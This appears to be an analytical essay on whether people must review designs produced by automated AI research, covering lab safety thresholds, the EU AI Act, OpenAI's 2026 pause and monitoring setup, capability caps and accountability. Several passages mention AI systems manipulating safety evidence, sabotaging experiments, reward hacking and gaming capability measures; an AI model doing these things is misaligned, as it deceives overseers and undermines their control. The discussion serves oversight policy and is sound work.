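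The statement as quoted doesn't define an improvement or specify how much one approval can cover. AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, produced 99 rewrites while running unattended for eight days. Requiring approval for every rewrite would stop a lot of harmless prompt tuning, but if one approval covers the whole run, a laboratory could approve a complete successor model with one signature. "Assistance" sounds stricter, since a person would have to take part in the work, but the quoted statement doesn't specify how large that part must be.

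Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means nothing if the person doesn't understand the design, so they propose comprehension audits. They also cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line around automated AI research. One warned that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people are worried about. But a vague line is also a problem, because a company can always argue that it hasn't reached it.

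### Where three companies draw the line

The leading laboratories have set thresholds in their safety frameworks for when automated research becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These thresholds do not cover when a company may stop reviewing designs.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold that the company can cross in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is if AI's abilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The second also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

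Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, which is more than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as well:

```
one normal year:            3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power
one year at double pace:    9 × 9 = 81 times
```

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar ideas but set different thresholds. The thresholds below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

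| Company | Threshold for speed | Threshold for replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the pace without significant help from AI | All its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost |
| OpenAI | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Any team at Google that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |

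OpenAI's row shows its highest level, "Critical". At that level, its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A lower level, "High", applies when a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would.

The same laboratory could exceed one company's threshold and fall well short of another's. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier pace, almost reaches Anthropic's threshold but is far below the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI's requires. Google DeepMind's threshold has no number, so the company has to judge for itself what "substantially" means.

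### How a company decides that it has crossed

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of only 16 staff.

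Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, since 0.83^16 is about 5%. In its original review, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and criticised the company for overlooking the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its method could easily have produced a wrong one. Other evidence, including its own tests, led METR to agree that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only what Anthropic presented.

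*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) describes a document for investors, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) tested an early version of that model in September and was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

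Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future. Declaring early also makes sense, since benchmarks lag behind research and Anthropic admits that it has missed an acceleration before. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast, so they can't check it. Zinner points out that the document doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when.

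Specialists disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold before the declaration. Ajeya Cotra judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it had. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the confidential evidence. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July. A threshold that specialists can interpret in two ways is a poor trigger for an automatic rule, though it can still force a company to explain itself.

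### What crossing the line changes

If Anthropic meets its threshold, it isn't obliged to stop or to have people review more designs. It plans to record all critical work on AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' tendencies systematically, and have at least one outside expert review its reports.

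Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to making its models acceptably safe whatever its rivals did. The current policy separates the company's plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but if every laboratory makes the same argument, none will pause.

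Anthropic recommends industry-wide that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, developers consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence. This matters for the test of p, c and L, because a company that gets its estimate of p from its own agents would be relying on those agents to decide how closely people should watch them. Another industry-wide recommendation includes code review as a way to limit sabotage by AI, but doesn't require a person to do it.

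An earlier version of the investor document came closest to promising human review. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. Much will depend on how much supervision counts as "substantial", and Anthropic will face constant commercial pressure to interpret the word loosely. On the reading of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core business plan is to close the loop of self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

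### Measuring what review achieves

For ordinary code, a company doesn't have to guess p and c. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far automation has gone and how it affects oversight. Several track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

The most useful measure for the review test is the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people checked it. Suppose a company takes 20,000 low-risk code changes, reviews a random half and follows all of them for six months:

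```
not reviewed:   400 of 10,000 have a serious defect    p = 4%
reviewed:       100 of 10,000 have a serious defect    c = 1 − 1/4 = 75%
```

The random choice matters because companies normally give their riskiest changes the most attention, so a simple comparison might show more defects in reviewed work and make review look harmful. A random trial still counts only the defects that somebody eventually finds, and it would take far too long for large AI models, because a laboratory trains only a few a year. It can show whether review can be dropped for small code changes, but not for the designs with the largest possible losses.

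Other measures suit those designs better. A company can secretly instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments and see how often the company's safeguards detect the attempts. It can survey staff on how much AI influenced major decisions, such as whether to start a training run. It can also keep a list of everything AI systems may do without human approval, which would at least show how much review the company had already dropped. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, since companies may not want to publish them.

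Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has decided what value of these measures would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their automation, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger a limit. For code changes, that level could be the break-even value of p. For a new training recipe, a company would have to choose the level without knowing L, and should do so before seeing the results.

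### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is law, unlike the companies' frameworks. Article 14 requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, although Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is vague about how well. They must also be able to override its output and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

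The classification depends mainly on what a system is for. The list includes software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, but not the design of new AI models. The Act also exempts AI built solely for scientific research, and research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. Article 14 therefore seems not to cover an agent that writes training recipes inside a laboratory, but it does cover a tool that ranks job applicants, even if the same agent helped build the model the tool runs on.

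The exemption makes sense for research that stays in the laboratory, since such research rarely hurts anyone outside. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that this assumption can fail. The Act separately requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a person to examine each design.

Financial regulation has a similar gap. Bodkin and colleagues found that American bank regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the 2026 version of their detailed guidance on checking the models banks use, because the technology is new and changing quickly. Some older industries go further than Article 14 and certify people as well as machines. Nuclear reactor operators, for example, have to prove what they know, but their examiners can test them against well-understood physics, which has no equivalent in AI.

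### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

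The August security restrictions, which confined the company's Astra models to more secure computers, followed early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the week after 7 August, these models' computing fell by 59.2%, while that of other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI published only these percentages, but they imply the rest:

| Computing power, with the total before = 100 | Before | A week later |
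|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Its share dropped sharply, but total computing fell by only about 2%. The starting week for this comparison was unusual because much of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August was used to test the new safety measures.

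The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures measure how much a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction did keep one dangerous model in a secure place, as OpenAI intended. But a rule meant to slow AI development overall would achieve little if it covered only the most capable model, because companies would move their chips to the next most capable one.

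OpenAI also changed how people take part in oversight. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and more powerful AI systems investigate anything suspicious. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it watches, which is a lot for supervision in which people see only what the machines flag. A laboratory running thousands of agents may not be able to do more, but this supervision works only if the detectors pick up the problem.

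### Limiting capability instead of reviewing designs

If nobody can estimate L for a very capable model, another option is to cap models' capabilities. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

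Such a limit needs a yardstick. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

```
perplexity = 1 / (typical probability that the model gave to the correct next word)
```

A model that typically gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model might score 3. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity in an afternoon, without a forecast or staff survey.

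Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a laboratory could make its model worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at research. Kaplan also expects a cap to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or running experiments while barely improving its predictions of ordinary text. This objection is strong because reinforcement learning is also where reward hacking arises. A combination of measures would be harder to game, but it would also be harder to agree on.

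Some proposals would limit the research process directly. Bodkin and colleagues mention checkpoints based on a model's abilities, caps on the computing used to make models more capable, and a mandatory delay before a laboratory may use a new model for AI research. If a laboratory finished a model every two months and had to wait six, its agents would always be about three generations behind its newest model. People would have time to find faults in each model before it helped build another. But the laboratory would lose much of the speed it wanted from automation, and it would be tempted to cheat if it suspected its rivals were cheating.

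In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for AI legislation and argues that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's investor document to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but wants the other restrictions to apply to the whole industry.

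### Who answers for a design nobody reviewed

Suppose an automated system designs a part, approves it and puts it into use, and the part injures someone. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, *Hastings Center Report*, 2026) describes a "responsibility gap" in such cases. The system can't be held accountable because it isn't a moral agent. The people involved may have lacked the training to check the work, or the work may have been too complicated for anyone to check, so they aren't fully responsible either.

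The essay suggests making one member of each research team an "AI guarantor", who would answer for the integrity of everything AI contributed. This is simple and requires someone to check the work. But a guarantor who can't follow the work, or has no power to delay it, would only be a convenient person to blame. The role makes sense if the guarantor can reject a design and has few enough designs to examine each one carefully.

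When a company deliberately leaves a design unreviewed, the responsibility gap is smaller than it looks, because somebody decided that review wasn't worth its cost and somebody supplied the estimates of p, c and L. Those people can answer for that decision even if they never saw the design. Someone who made a reasonable estimate that turned out badly should be treated differently from someone who chose a number to avoid a delay. Chan and colleagues' list of what AI may do without approval would be a good place to record who gave each permission and why. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* makes a similar demand of scientists, who may be tempted to hand over too much responsibility and give the agents too little direction.

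Hosseini and colleagues also want laboratories and professional bodies to reserve some tasks for people even where AI does them well. Their examples include routine experiments that teach students how to do research, and final decisions about which research to fund or publish. They also worry that with fewer researchers, fewer people will have the knowledge and courage to expose misconduct, which has often come to light only because a colleague spoke up. The formula p × c × L doesn't include any of these considerations. For example, a junior engineer's review of a harmless code change may save the company only $36 today, but the engineer also learns to review a chip by doing such reviews.
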